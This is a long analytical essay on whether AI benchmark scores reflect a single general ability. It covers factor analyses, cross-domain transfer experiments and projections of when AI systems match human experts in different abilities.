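Epoch AI gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because benchmark scores are highly correlated. Epoch says the index combines 41 benchmarks. No model has been tested on all of them. Old models were never tested on the newest benchmarks, and new models get nearly everything right on the oldest ones. Epoch therefore uses models tested on several benchmarks to work out the benchmarks' relative difficulty, and a model gets a higher score for doing well on harder ones.

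An invented example shows how this kind of linking works. Suppose that a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on its ability $\theta$ and the difficulty $\beta$ of the test, through a formula common in educational testing:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Two models with no test in common can be placed on one scale if a third model has taken both tests. For example, an old model might score 50 per cent on an easy test, a newer one 90 per cent on the easy test and 20 per cent on a hard test, and the newest 80 per cent on the hard test. If the easy test has difficulty 0, the old model has ability 0 and the middle model 2.2. The middle model's 20 per cent score then implies that the hard test has difficulty 3.6, which gives the newest model an ability of about 5.0.

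The example assumes that the middle model has the same ability on both tests. If the easy test were about law and the hard one about programming, a model good at law and bad at programming would make the programming test look harder than it is, and later programming models would all look better than they are. This error is smaller when the general factor is stronger. Across the benchmarks in Epoch's correlation study, the median correlation with the ECI was 0.90, and the lowest was 0.46. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the benchmarks are also part of the index. Epoch now also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

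### Why release dates inflate the correlations

Suppose that two benchmarks test unrelated abilities and that scores on both rise over time. Let *D* be a model's release date, measured in units in which each score rises by one point, and let each score have its own independent noise with a variance of 1:

$$X = D + \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = D + \varepsilon_2$$

The only thing the two scores share is the date, so their covariance is the variance of the dates, $\sigma^2$. Each score has a variance of $\sigma^2 + 1$. The correlation is therefore

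$$r = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1}$$

With a standard deviation of 2 in release dates, the correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it is 0.09/1.09, or about 0.08. The last column below gives the earlier formula's result for five such tests.

| Standard deviation of release dates | Correlation between two tests | First component's share, five tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 27% |
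| 1 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 92% |

A researcher who pooled models from many years would find a strong general factor here, even though the abilities are unrelated. The factor would almost disappear if the researcher compared only models from the same few months.

Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. Its results for METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could differ far more from those of other tests.

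Benchmark scores have risen over the years, which is part of what people mean when they say that AI abilities improve together. But almost any two quantities that rise steadily for six years will be strongly correlated, even if one rises four times as fast as the other.

### A general factor that seemed to weaken

Krakauer estimated how much of the general factor remains after controlling for time. He collected scores for 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025. Nineteen of them had results on all five of his main benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (contest problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance.

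He then fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores against release date and kept only each model's distance from the line. A positive distance meant that a model scored higher than usual for its date. The distances still correlated at 0.71 on average between benchmarks, and the first component still captured 77 per cent of their variance. Release date therefore doesn't fully explain the general factor. Some models are better than others of the same age at all five tests, perhaps because their developers spent more on them.

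Krakauer also divided the models into periods and analysed four of the benchmarks, without GPQA Diamond, in each.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He calls this the rise and fall of the general factor. He says that until early 2024 every developer built larger models and trained them on more data, and all abilities rose together. Developers then began to specialise, building models that reason at length before answering, models trained especially for code, and models that use tools. If he is right, AI abilities have been diverging, which would be evidence against AI matching experts in every field at about the same time.

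The evidence for the fall is weak because the last period has only four models. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models, which removes any real connection between the tests, the first component still explained at least 64 per cent of the variance in one shuffle out of twenty. With four models, the share expected by chance is even higher. No second factor passed this shuffling test in any period where he could apply it.

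The decline from 92 to 80 per cent is based on more models, but the periods differ in length. The one with the highest share lasted about a year and the next one six months, whereas Krakauer assumes that each lasts only a few months when he argues that the trend over time hardly matters within a period. A narrower range of dates lowers correlations by itself, as the example with release dates shows. Ceilings also lower correlations, because once most new models get nearly everything right on GSM8K or HumanEval, the remaining differences are largely noise.

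Pooling all the models hides any decline in the first component's share of the variance. When Krakauer added the models one by one in order of release, that share never fell below 90 per cent on the four benchmarks, because the gap between old and new models outweighed any differences among the new ones.

The evidence for one apparent exception to the general factor is weak. Krakauer reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and interprets it as near-independence between writing code and hard general knowledge. But MMLU-Pro is recent, so only newer models have scores on it, and many of those were already close to the maximum score on HumanEval. Only nine models had results on all six benchmarks in that comparison, so a measured correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.69.

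After subtracting the general factor from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that progress in one ability comes partly at the expense of others, but arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same average. These benchmarks have almost equal weights, so subtracting the general factor leaves each model with remainders that add up to about zero, and any above zero must be offset by others below it. With five benchmarks, the correlations then average about −0.25 whether or not there is any trade-off. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond were still positively correlated (0.59), as were GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), which suggests that difficult reasoning and routine execution are partly separate abilities.

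### Why the number of factors changes

Burnell and colleagues found three factors, Haznitrama and colleagues found one, and Epoch found one and a possible second. These results can all be correct, because the number of factors depends on which models are in the table.

Suppose a model scores $g + s$ on one group of tests and $g - s$ on another, where *g* is how good the model is overall and *s* is how far it specialises. If *g* has a variance of 4 and *s* a variance of 0.25, the general factor accounts for 94 per cent of the variance in scores, and an analyst would probably dismiss the rest as noise. If the analyst keeps only models of similar quality, so that *g* also has a variance of 0.25, the general factor and specialisation account for half each, even though the models specialise no more than before.

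A table that includes both tiny and huge models will therefore tend to produce one factor. A table of leading models from the same few months is more likely to show specialisation, but it will also have few rows, so a single model or company can make a large difference. Epoch's "Claudiness" might not have appeared without Anthropic's models. In Krakauer's five-benchmark data, adding DeepSeek V3 changed the make-up of the general factor more than adding any other model did.

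### Missing scores and similar tests

Most tables of benchmark scores are incomplete. Krakauer had results for only 246 of the 546 combinations of model and benchmark. He had MMLU scores for 77 per cent of his models, but scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified for only 21 per cent. The missing results aren't random, because developers choose which scores to publish and may prefer the flattering ones.

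PCA needs a complete table of scores, so the analyst has to drop models or fill the gaps. Epoch AI left out models with fewer than eight scores, then estimated each missing score from the five models with the most similar results. This is sensible, but it assumes that a model also resembles those five on the missing test, so it probably removes some of the irregular strengths and weaknesses that the analysis is meant to detect.

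The choice of tests may matter more than the gaps. Most of the benchmarks in these studies cover mathematics, code, science questions and short puzzles, which a computer can mark automatically. None covers running a research centre's finances or planning an event, the kinds of work where some people expect AI to catch up last. A general factor among the existing benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about such work.

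Developers also work to improve their models' benchmark scores, so scores can rise together even if the abilities are separate, as in Epoch's contingent world. Contamination, where test questions get into the training data, can strengthen or weaken correlations. If one benchmark leaks, only that score rises, and its correlation with the rest weakens. If a company trains on material resembling every popular benchmark, all the scores rise together and its models look generally able.

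### Whether the scores measure abilities

Construct validity is the social-science term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, applies the idea to AI benchmarks. Scores on two mathematics tests should correlate, because the tests are meant to measure the same ability, and they should correlate more with each other than with scores on a history quiz. Otherwise there is no reason to distinguish mathematical ability from a general ability to do well on benchmarks. Epoch's medians of 0.79 and 0.68 meet the first standard well but the second only modestly.

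Kearns's main objection is that a general factor may measure the size of the models. He used scores for 4,395 openly available models on 19 short tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which include spotting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and keeping track of objects as they are shuffled. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, with pairs ranging from 0.93 for two tasks about looking up items in a list to 0.11 for judging sentences about sport and working out who is lying. The average fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the score that each model's size would predict, so size accounts for only part of the agreement.

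An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores produced a dominant factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance. Kearns then built a version of the analysis in which model size influences the abilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve. It produced three factors instead, corresponding roughly to simple counting and parsing (41 per cent), reasoning and common sense (36 per cent), and keeping track of many steps (14 per cent). He concludes that the single factor was an illusion created by model size.

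His own results, however, suggest that the S-shaped curve, not the correction for size, broke up the dominant factor. When he ran the analysis with the curve but without any information about size, he got almost the same split: 41, 37 and 14 per cent. Including size did improve the model on measures that weigh fit against the number of adjustable parameters. But the number of AI abilities such an analysis finds may depend on a technical choice about how scores relate to ability.

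Kearns also questions whether AI models form a population in the way people do. A psychologist tests a sample of people and applies the result to people in general. But companies release only the models that did well in their own tests, new models replace old ones every few months, and many models are modified copies of others. A correlation among last year's models may therefore not hold for next year's.

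### From rankings to dates

These studies show that models which rank high on one common benchmark tend to rank high on others, even among models of similar age or size. A model's score on one benchmark can therefore be partly predicted from its scores on others. Kearns hid one of his 19 tasks at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the hidden task to estimate how it related to those abilities, then predicted the highest 20 per cent. On average, his squared error was about a third of that from predictions based on model size alone.

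The errors behind this average varied widely by task. The error was 0.08 for reading a table of penguins and 5.88, about 70 times as large, for working out when somebody could have gone to a certain place. If performance on one short puzzle can be this hard to predict from eighteen others, a high general score is weak evidence of how well an AI would do in a profession for which there is no test.

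Correlations can't show how far apart in time AI will reach expert level in different domains. Standardising the scores subtracts each test's average and divides by its spread, which removes both the level that AI has reached and its rate of progress. In the earlier three-domain example, perfectly correlated abilities still reached expert level two years apart.

In practice, scores rise at different rates even on MMLU and MATH, two benchmarks that belong to the same very strong general factor. In Krakauer's data, they rose by about 9 percentage points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH. If AI were 40 points below the experts on both and these rates held, it would catch up after about fourteen months on MATH and nearly four and a half years on MMLU. This is not a forecast, because real scores slow down near the top and a point on one test isn't worth the same as a point on another. The tables also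 contain no human experts, and an extension of the ECI adds human scores in an attempt to fill that gap.

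## Training experiments on transfer between domains

Researchers can train a model in a single domain and test it in others to find out whether, for example, learning mathematics makes it better at coding. Correlations between the two abilities can't show this, because they could also arise from developers training their models on both.

### How the experiments work

These experiments usually start from a base model, which has finished pre-training but has had little or no further training. Researchers test it in several domains, train it on problems from one of them, and run the tests again. They call any change in its scores in the other domains transfer, which is negative if the scores fall.

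A higher score on its own is hard to interpret, because almost any training can teach a model to answer in the form that the test expects. Researchers therefore also train copies of the model by another method or on a mixture of domains. For the claim about crossing dates, the most useful comparison is a copy that trains directly in the test domain, because it shows how much there was to gain. Let $\Delta_{j|i}$ be the change in the score in domain *j* after training in domain *i*. The transfer ratio is then

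$$\tau_{ij} = \frac{\Delta_{j|i}}{\Delta_{j|j}}$$

At a ratio of 1, training elsewhere works as well as direct training. At 0 it doesn't help, and below 0 it does harm.

The ratio matters most in domains that developers neglect. Suppose direct training would bring AI to expert level in some domain in two years. If developers train only on other domains and the ratio stays at 0.5, progress would be half as fast, so AI would take four years.

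### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, only on mathematics problems. They trained one copy by RL, rewarding each correct final answer. They trained the others by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate a larger Qwen model's solutions. The last column below shows results for a copy that imitated the larger model's long reasoning.

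| Test | Before | RL on mathematics | Imitation on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

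RL on mathematics raised scores on all eight tests outside mathematics, six of which are in the table. Imitation improved mathematics nearly as much but made the model worse at most other things. So transfer depends heavily on the training method, and a failure to transfer doesn't prove that two abilities are separate. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast in more than 20 open models from other developers, although those models also differed in many other ways.

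The size of the benefit is less certain. Huan and colleagues found that the average relative gain in the other reasoning tests was about 80 per cent of the average relative gain in mathematics. Most of that comes from planning, where the score rose sixfold. Without planning, the figure is about 15 per cent. Every training method they tried raised the planning score to at least 65, so the base model may have scored low because its answers were in the wrong format. The medicine score rose only 2.6 points, perhaps because practising mathematics adds no medical knowledge.

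The researchers think RL transfers better because it changes the model less. Training shifted the model's internal activity less with RL than with imitation. But on the tests that need little reasoning, the shift was almost the same for RL (36.9) as for the copy in the table trained by imitation (38.2), even though that copy's scores collapsed.

### Domains that needed their own training

A wider experiment suggests that transfer is limited. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used RL to train separate copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. Performance in mathematics, coding and science improved a good deal when the model trained on other domains. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting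 what a short program will do without running it) improved mainly when the model trained on them directly.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that pre-training explains the difference. The models' pre-training data already included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so training on almost any kind of reasoning could bring out what they had learned. But the researchers didn't measure how much of each domain was in that data, and the simulation problems come from Python programs, which are common in training data. Difficulty may also explain the pattern, since even within mathematics and coding, training in other domains raised scores much more on easy tests than on hard ones.

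The contrast was greatest on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house and owns which pet. A 7-billion-parameter model that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains scored 39.4. Three models that other groups had trained from the same base, mostly on mathematics and science problems, scored 1.0 or less. The first model had the advantage of having practised zebra puzzles, but the other three could barely do them despite extensive training in step-by-step reasoning.

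Copies trained on all six domains together did about as well in each domain as copies that specialised in it, and sometimes better. Even in Epoch's contingent world, developers may therefore be able to improve many abilities in one model without much conflict between them, as long as they have training problems for each.

Specialising further can reduce transfer. Keeping only the harder mathematics problems raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 15.8 to 21.7, but lowered its score on the short programming tasks of HumanEval from 82.3 to 73.1.

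### From checkable work to conversation

Training experiments can test Dario Amodei's claim that skill carries over from checkable tasks to others. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts each. One copy solved mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another responded to open-ended requests, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored its responses.

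Transfer from conversation to mathematics was nearly complete. Training on conversation raised the score on MATH500, a set of contest problems, from 71.6 to 79.2, while training on mathematics raised it to 79.8. The transfer ratio was therefore 0.93. However, the conversation prompts covered many subjects and may have included some mathematics.

Training on mathematics improved conversation less. On AlpacaEval, where another AI model compares responses to open-ended requests, the score rose from 4.3 to 29.9 after training on mathematics and to 61.2 after training on conversation, so mathematics produced 45% of the gain that conversation did. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, it produced 71%. Training on more checkable problems would probably not have closed the gap, since a model trained on 46 times as many, from a wide range of subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

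Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter model. The copy trained on conversation had also been trained to score well with a reward model, which may rate responses much as the judge does. It still won by 21.9 to 8.9 on AlpacaEval with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge. These results support Amodei in part, since a good deal of skill carried over, but writing a response that a judge rates highly is very different from planning a mission to Mars.

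### Agents in new surroundings

Transfer was much worse when models had to act over many steps. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in four text-based simulations: a household, an online shop, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The model could do almost nothing in the laboratory, so the researchers first trained it to imitate examples from every simulation except Sokoban. They then trained copies by RL, each in one simulation. The table gives the percentage of tasks each copy completed, with the simulation used for its RL training in bold.

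| RL training | Household | Shop | Sokoban | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Household | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Shop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| Laboratory | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Each copy improved in the domain where it trained, by 36 points on average, and got worse in all the others, by about 4 points. The largest fall was in the laboratory simulation after household training, with a transfer ratio of −0.40, although both simulations involve finding and handling objects. Evidently, domains that look alike to a person can share little that a model can reuse.

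Liu and colleagues found that models kept more of their skills in other simulations when the training simulation had long descriptions and required long plans. This could be a coincidence, since they used only four simulations, so they tested the effect of longer descriptions by adding irrelevant details to what the model read. With these details added, training on the shop simulation raised the household score to 25.8, above its starting level. In the eight other cases they tried from the same starting point, the score stayed below its starting level, though it was usually higher than without the added details.

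Earlier exposure to a domain also affected how training elsewhere changed a model's score in it. After Sokoban training, the shop score fell from 38.3 to 34.0 in the model that had imitated shop examples, and from 34.4 to 15.0 in a version without that imitation stage. The examples didn't include Sokoban, and the Sokoban score fell after household or shop training if the model had gone through the imitation stage, but rose slightly if it hadn't. This fits the idea that what a model has already seen affects transfer, though here exposure mostly prevented forgetting and didn't produce new gains.

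### Conflicting results from larger models

Two Chinese developers have reported experiments on models many times larger, with opposite results. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, Aixin Liu, Aoxue Mei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) found that RL on coding and web search alone did not improve three tests of general tool use, one of which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. RL on 4,417 artificial tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget, improved all three, although the model had not trained with the tools in those tests. Skill therefore carried over from one kind of tool use to another, but apparently not from coding.

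Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a 309-billion-parameter model that did improve at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning as a result of RL on coding. The companies started from different models and used different data, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

Xiaomi nevertheless trains separate specialists in search, coding, tool use, mathematics and other fields, because it found that improving one skill often made others worse. It then trains a final model that writes its own answers while the specialists correct it word by word. This raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 67.8 to 73.4, close to the coding specialist's 74.2, but the creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. DeepSeek also prepares coding and general agent tasks separately, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and uses failures reported by its employees to decide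 what to add. Neither company seems to expect coding practice alone to be enough.

### New skill or hidden ability

A model may improve in a domain it didn't train on without learning anything new there. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or deliberately wrong. Such gains can't come from learning to solve the training problems. Yin and colleagues found that training on 1,000 conversation prompts raised HumanEval scores as much as training on 5,000, which also suggests that the model already had much of the ability. But reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6 per cent to about 20 per cent, so more than the format of the answers changed.

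Giving a model many attempts at each problem helps show whether training enabled it to solve new problems or only made correct answers more frequent. With 64 attempts, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model in Cheng and colleagues' study solved as many AIME problems as the trained one, so training had mainly made correct answers more frequent. The trained 32-billion-parameter model still solved more than its untrained version. On zebra puzzles, both trained models solved problems that the untrained ones did not.

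If much of the transfer in these experiments comes from hidden ability, it may happen only once. The leading models have already had a lot of RL, so more training in one domain might improve the others less than it does in a fresh base model. However, larger models might learn more general methods. Cheng and colleagues saw no sign of this, since the pattern of transfer was much the same at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, but 32 billion is still small.

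### What would count as evidence at frontier scale

These experiments are small and short. Yin and colleagues' runs took about three hours on eight graphics processors, and Liu and colleagues trained for 150 steps. Several of the studies use Qwen models, whose mathematical ability is unusually easy to bring out. Most of the tests are short questions or text games, which are similar in form to the training problems even when the subject differs. *Long Grounded Thoughts* (2025) reports transfer to more distant tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on problems about images gained 4.1 points on the text questions of MMLU-Pro, 3.0 on questions about music and 0.3 on speech. None of the studies included a task like running an institution's finances.

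A frontier developer could run a better experiment, because it knows what its models have trained on. It would choose several fields of paid work in advance, such as tax advice and event planning, and exclude them from one model's RL training. A second model would train on those fields as well, using the same total computing power. Transfer ratios near 1 on the hardest tasks in all the excluded fields would be strong evidence for a shared ability, if the ratios stayed there as training continued and random rewards didn't produce the same gains. If the first model improved in the excluded fields but then levelled off well below the second, separate investment would be the better explanation.

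## Comparisons with human experts, ability by ability

The most direct way to estimate when AI matches top experts at each ability is to give people and AI systems the same tests, but few tests have scores from real experts. Researchers therefore estimate the missing scores with statistical models, measure AI by how long people need for the tasks it can do, or compare it with people less skilled than top experts.

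### People and models on four scales

The ECI ranks AI models but includes no human scores. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, first tried adding people to a single scale and found that they didn't fit. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Many models do the opposite, so a single scale would have to put people above these models for the puzzles and below them for the science.

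In September 2026 the Lab published a model with four abilities instead of one. It treats nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of domain experts, as test-takers alongside the AI models. Each benchmark has a difficulty and four weights, which represent how much each ability counts towards the score. The expected score of test-taker *i* on benchmark *j* is

$$E[s_{ij}] = c_j + \frac{1-c_j}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} w_{jk}\theta_{ik}\,-\,d_j\right)}}$$

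Here $\theta_{ik}$ is the test-taker's level in ability *k*, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of that ability, and $d_j$ is the difficulty. The guessing floor $c_j$ is the score from answering at random, such as 0.25 on a test with four options per question.

Suppose a four-option test has difficulty 2 and gives two abilities a weight of 1 each. A person with a level of 1.5 in both has a weighted total of 3 and an expected score of 80 per cent. A model with 3 in one ability and 0 in the other has the same total and so the same expected score. The formula lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, which many jobs don't allow. The Lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

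Even the simpler version needed extra assumptions, because the Lab had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, or about six per test-taker. Without them, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The Lab therefore added two assumptions. The first is that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and committees at least as good as their members. The second, which the scores can override, is that each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, is better than its predecessor. All ten runs then produced the same four abilities, which predicted held-out scores far better than a single scale did.

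| Ability | Benchmarks that depend on it most | Best AI at the end of August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, WMDP, FrontierMath | Above every human group | Already crossed |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro, GBAEval | Reaching skilled generalists | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Around skilled generalists | Domain experts in spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
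| Older question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Untested | None |

People appear to lead in older question-answering only because nobody has run the main benchmarks for it on recent models. The other projections assume that the best AI will keep improving at the rate of the past year and a half, which is plausible in the short run. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score rose from 153 in November 2025 to 162 in June 2026, with no sign of a slowdown.

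### How reliable the projected dates are

AI's lead over experts in science reflects recall of facts across a whole field more than the ability to do research, as the Lab itself says of its science result. On the chemistry part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, the best model scored 81 per cent and domain experts scored 43 per cent. A test that covers all of chemistry rewards a breadth of knowledge that no chemist has or needs.

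The four-ability model also puts every AI system since 2023 above all the human groups in science, which conflicts with results on GPQA, a science test. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests on which AI has overtaken experts, including GPQA. When GPQA came out in late 2023, PhD-level experts scored 65 per cent and the best AI system scored 39 per cent. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.7 per cent in December 2024. AI therefore overtook the experts on GPQA about a year later than the four-ability model implies.

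The position of experts in fluid intelligence is uncertain for a different reason. Ordinary people mostly took the tests that people find easy, while experts mostly took the hard ones. The Lab's assumption guarantees that experts rank no lower than generalists on abstract puzzles, but it doesn't determine how much higher they rank. If most people solve nearly all the puzzles, their scores also provide little information about the gap. The size of the gap determines whether AI reaches the experts in spring 2027 or at a very different time.

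Four of the ten runs also put the human groups in different places. In those four, people are much weaker at agentic work, where AI is about to overtake every group, and stronger at fluid intelligence, where the best AI is still below the average person. Both versions fit the scores equally well. In the six-run version, AI reaches expert level in the two abilities within months of each other, but in the four-run version it reaches expert level at agentic work before it reaches the average person's level in fluid intelligence. Even in the six-run version, the 95 per cent intervals extend several more years, in some cases to about 2035.

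### Models released since the projections

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, days after the Lab made its projections. The most relevant result is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software adapted to OpenAI's model. With the adapted software, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

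The two scores differ because of what the model can remember. The standard software lets a model keep the notes it chooses to write, as Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains, while the adapted software also preserves its internal reasoning from one move to the next. The higher score seems fairer for comparing the model with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move, but the lower one is better for comparing models from different companies.

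AI may therefore be ahead of the Lab's schedule for fluid intelligence. But Astra was compared with typical human testers, and beating them doesn't show that it outperforms domain experts. ARC-AGI-3 also isn't one of the puzzles that define the Lab's scale. To find out whether Astra has already reached the level projected for spring 2027, someone would have to add its scores to the model and rerun it.

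Progress in agentic work is less dramatic. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. It scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow. These figures don't include scores for expert committees, so they can't confirm or contradict the projection for mid-2027.

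### Task lengths in nine domains

A time horizon compares AI with people by measuring tasks in the time a person would need to do them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, first measured time horizons on software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks without rerunning most of the tests.

The calculation assumes that the longer a task takes a person, the less likely AI is to complete it. If a benchmark has separate results for easier and harder tasks, METR can estimate how quickly the success rate falls. If only an overall score is available, METR assumes the same rate of decline as in its software tasks, where each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. At that rate, a system with a time horizon of two minutes would complete only about 3 per cent of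 tasks that take a person 100 minutes.

| Domain | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming and software | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving, from Tesla data | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

METR found no domain in which exponential growth was clearly slowing. It left video out of the main comparison because the length of a video barely affected how well models answered questions about it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, scored 82 per cent on clips under two minutes and 67 per cent on videos of 30 minutes to an hour. A person can also skip through a long video, so its length is a poor measure of the work involved.

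If two domains improve at the same pace, the delay between them is the number of doublings separating their time horizons multiplied by the time each doubling takes. The same calculation applies to automation costs in Catalini and colleagues' model. A 40- to 100-fold gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, operating a computer is 21 to 27 months behind software tasks. METR similarly puts the delay at about two years. Between the end of 2026 and mid-2027, AI should be able to do tasks that involve operating a computer and are as long as the software tasks it could do in March 2025.

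This delay equals the time between AI matching experts in one domain and in the other only if AI has to reach the same task length in both. Suppose AI must handle ten-minute tasks to match an expert at office software, and ten-hour tasks to match one at programming. The target for office software is then 60 times shorter, or 5.9 doublings, which cancels almost the whole gap. AI would match the two experts within about three months of each other.

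Horizons that start out equal can also end up far apart if they grow at different rates. A horizon has to double 6.6 times to get from 100 minutes to 10,000, which is about a month of full-time work. That takes 13 months if it doubles every two months and 40 months if it doubles every six, and both rates fall within METR's range for science, mathematics and software. The 27-month difference matches the longest delay for operating a computer, so even domains that don't involve vision could reach 10,000 minutes more than two years apart. However, METR's growth rates are noisy, and a slow domain might speed up.

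### What time horizons leave out

Some of the gap for operating a computer may have little to do with vision. The OSWorld paper attributes 75 per cent of failures on its benchmark, where the model sees the screen as an image, to inaccurate mouse clicks. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where a model can read a web page's underlying structure as text. A defender of the single-event view therefore can't assume that better vision would close the whole gap.

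METR also had almost no other lagging domains to study, so it couldn't tell whether such domains usually catch up or stay behind. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of the nine benchmarks test. Benchmarks may also favour fast-moving fields, because people tend to build tests where they expect progress soon, and tests that are easy to score are also easy to use for reinforcement learning. Both effects would make the differences between domains look smaller than they are.

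METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes AI abilities as jagged and predicts a much wider range in real work, with horizons over all economically valuable tasks differing by several orders of magnitude. A gap of three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000, would be about ten doublings, or 40 months at four months per doubling. The delay would be longer if the lagging tasks improved more slowly than the leading ones.

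Ability varies considerably even within software. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeds about half the time, on average, on tasks that take a person that long. But of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completes about a third, always fails another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The crossing date for "software" would therefore depend heavily on which tasks the test included.

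METR's human testers also set a lower bar than the top experts in the claim. They are skilled professionals who average about five years of experience, but like a new employee or a freelancer, they know nothing about the project in advance. A programmer who already knew the code would often finish sooner. A 50 per cent success rate is also far below what most employers would accept. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Toby Ord in which the horizon at 80 per cent reliability is about a quarter as long. Reaching the same task length at that reliability would take two more doublings, or eight months.

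The comparison is harder to update for current models because METR can't precisely measure their time horizon on software, the domain that was ahead, with its current tasks. In May 2026 it added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. The gap between software and slower domains might have narrowed or widened since 2025.

### A profile of ten abilities

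*A Definition of AGI* uses a lower standard, a well-educated adult, but tests abilities that most benchmarks omit. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together. They chose ten broad abilities, adapted human tests for each, and made each ability worth up to 10 points out of 100.

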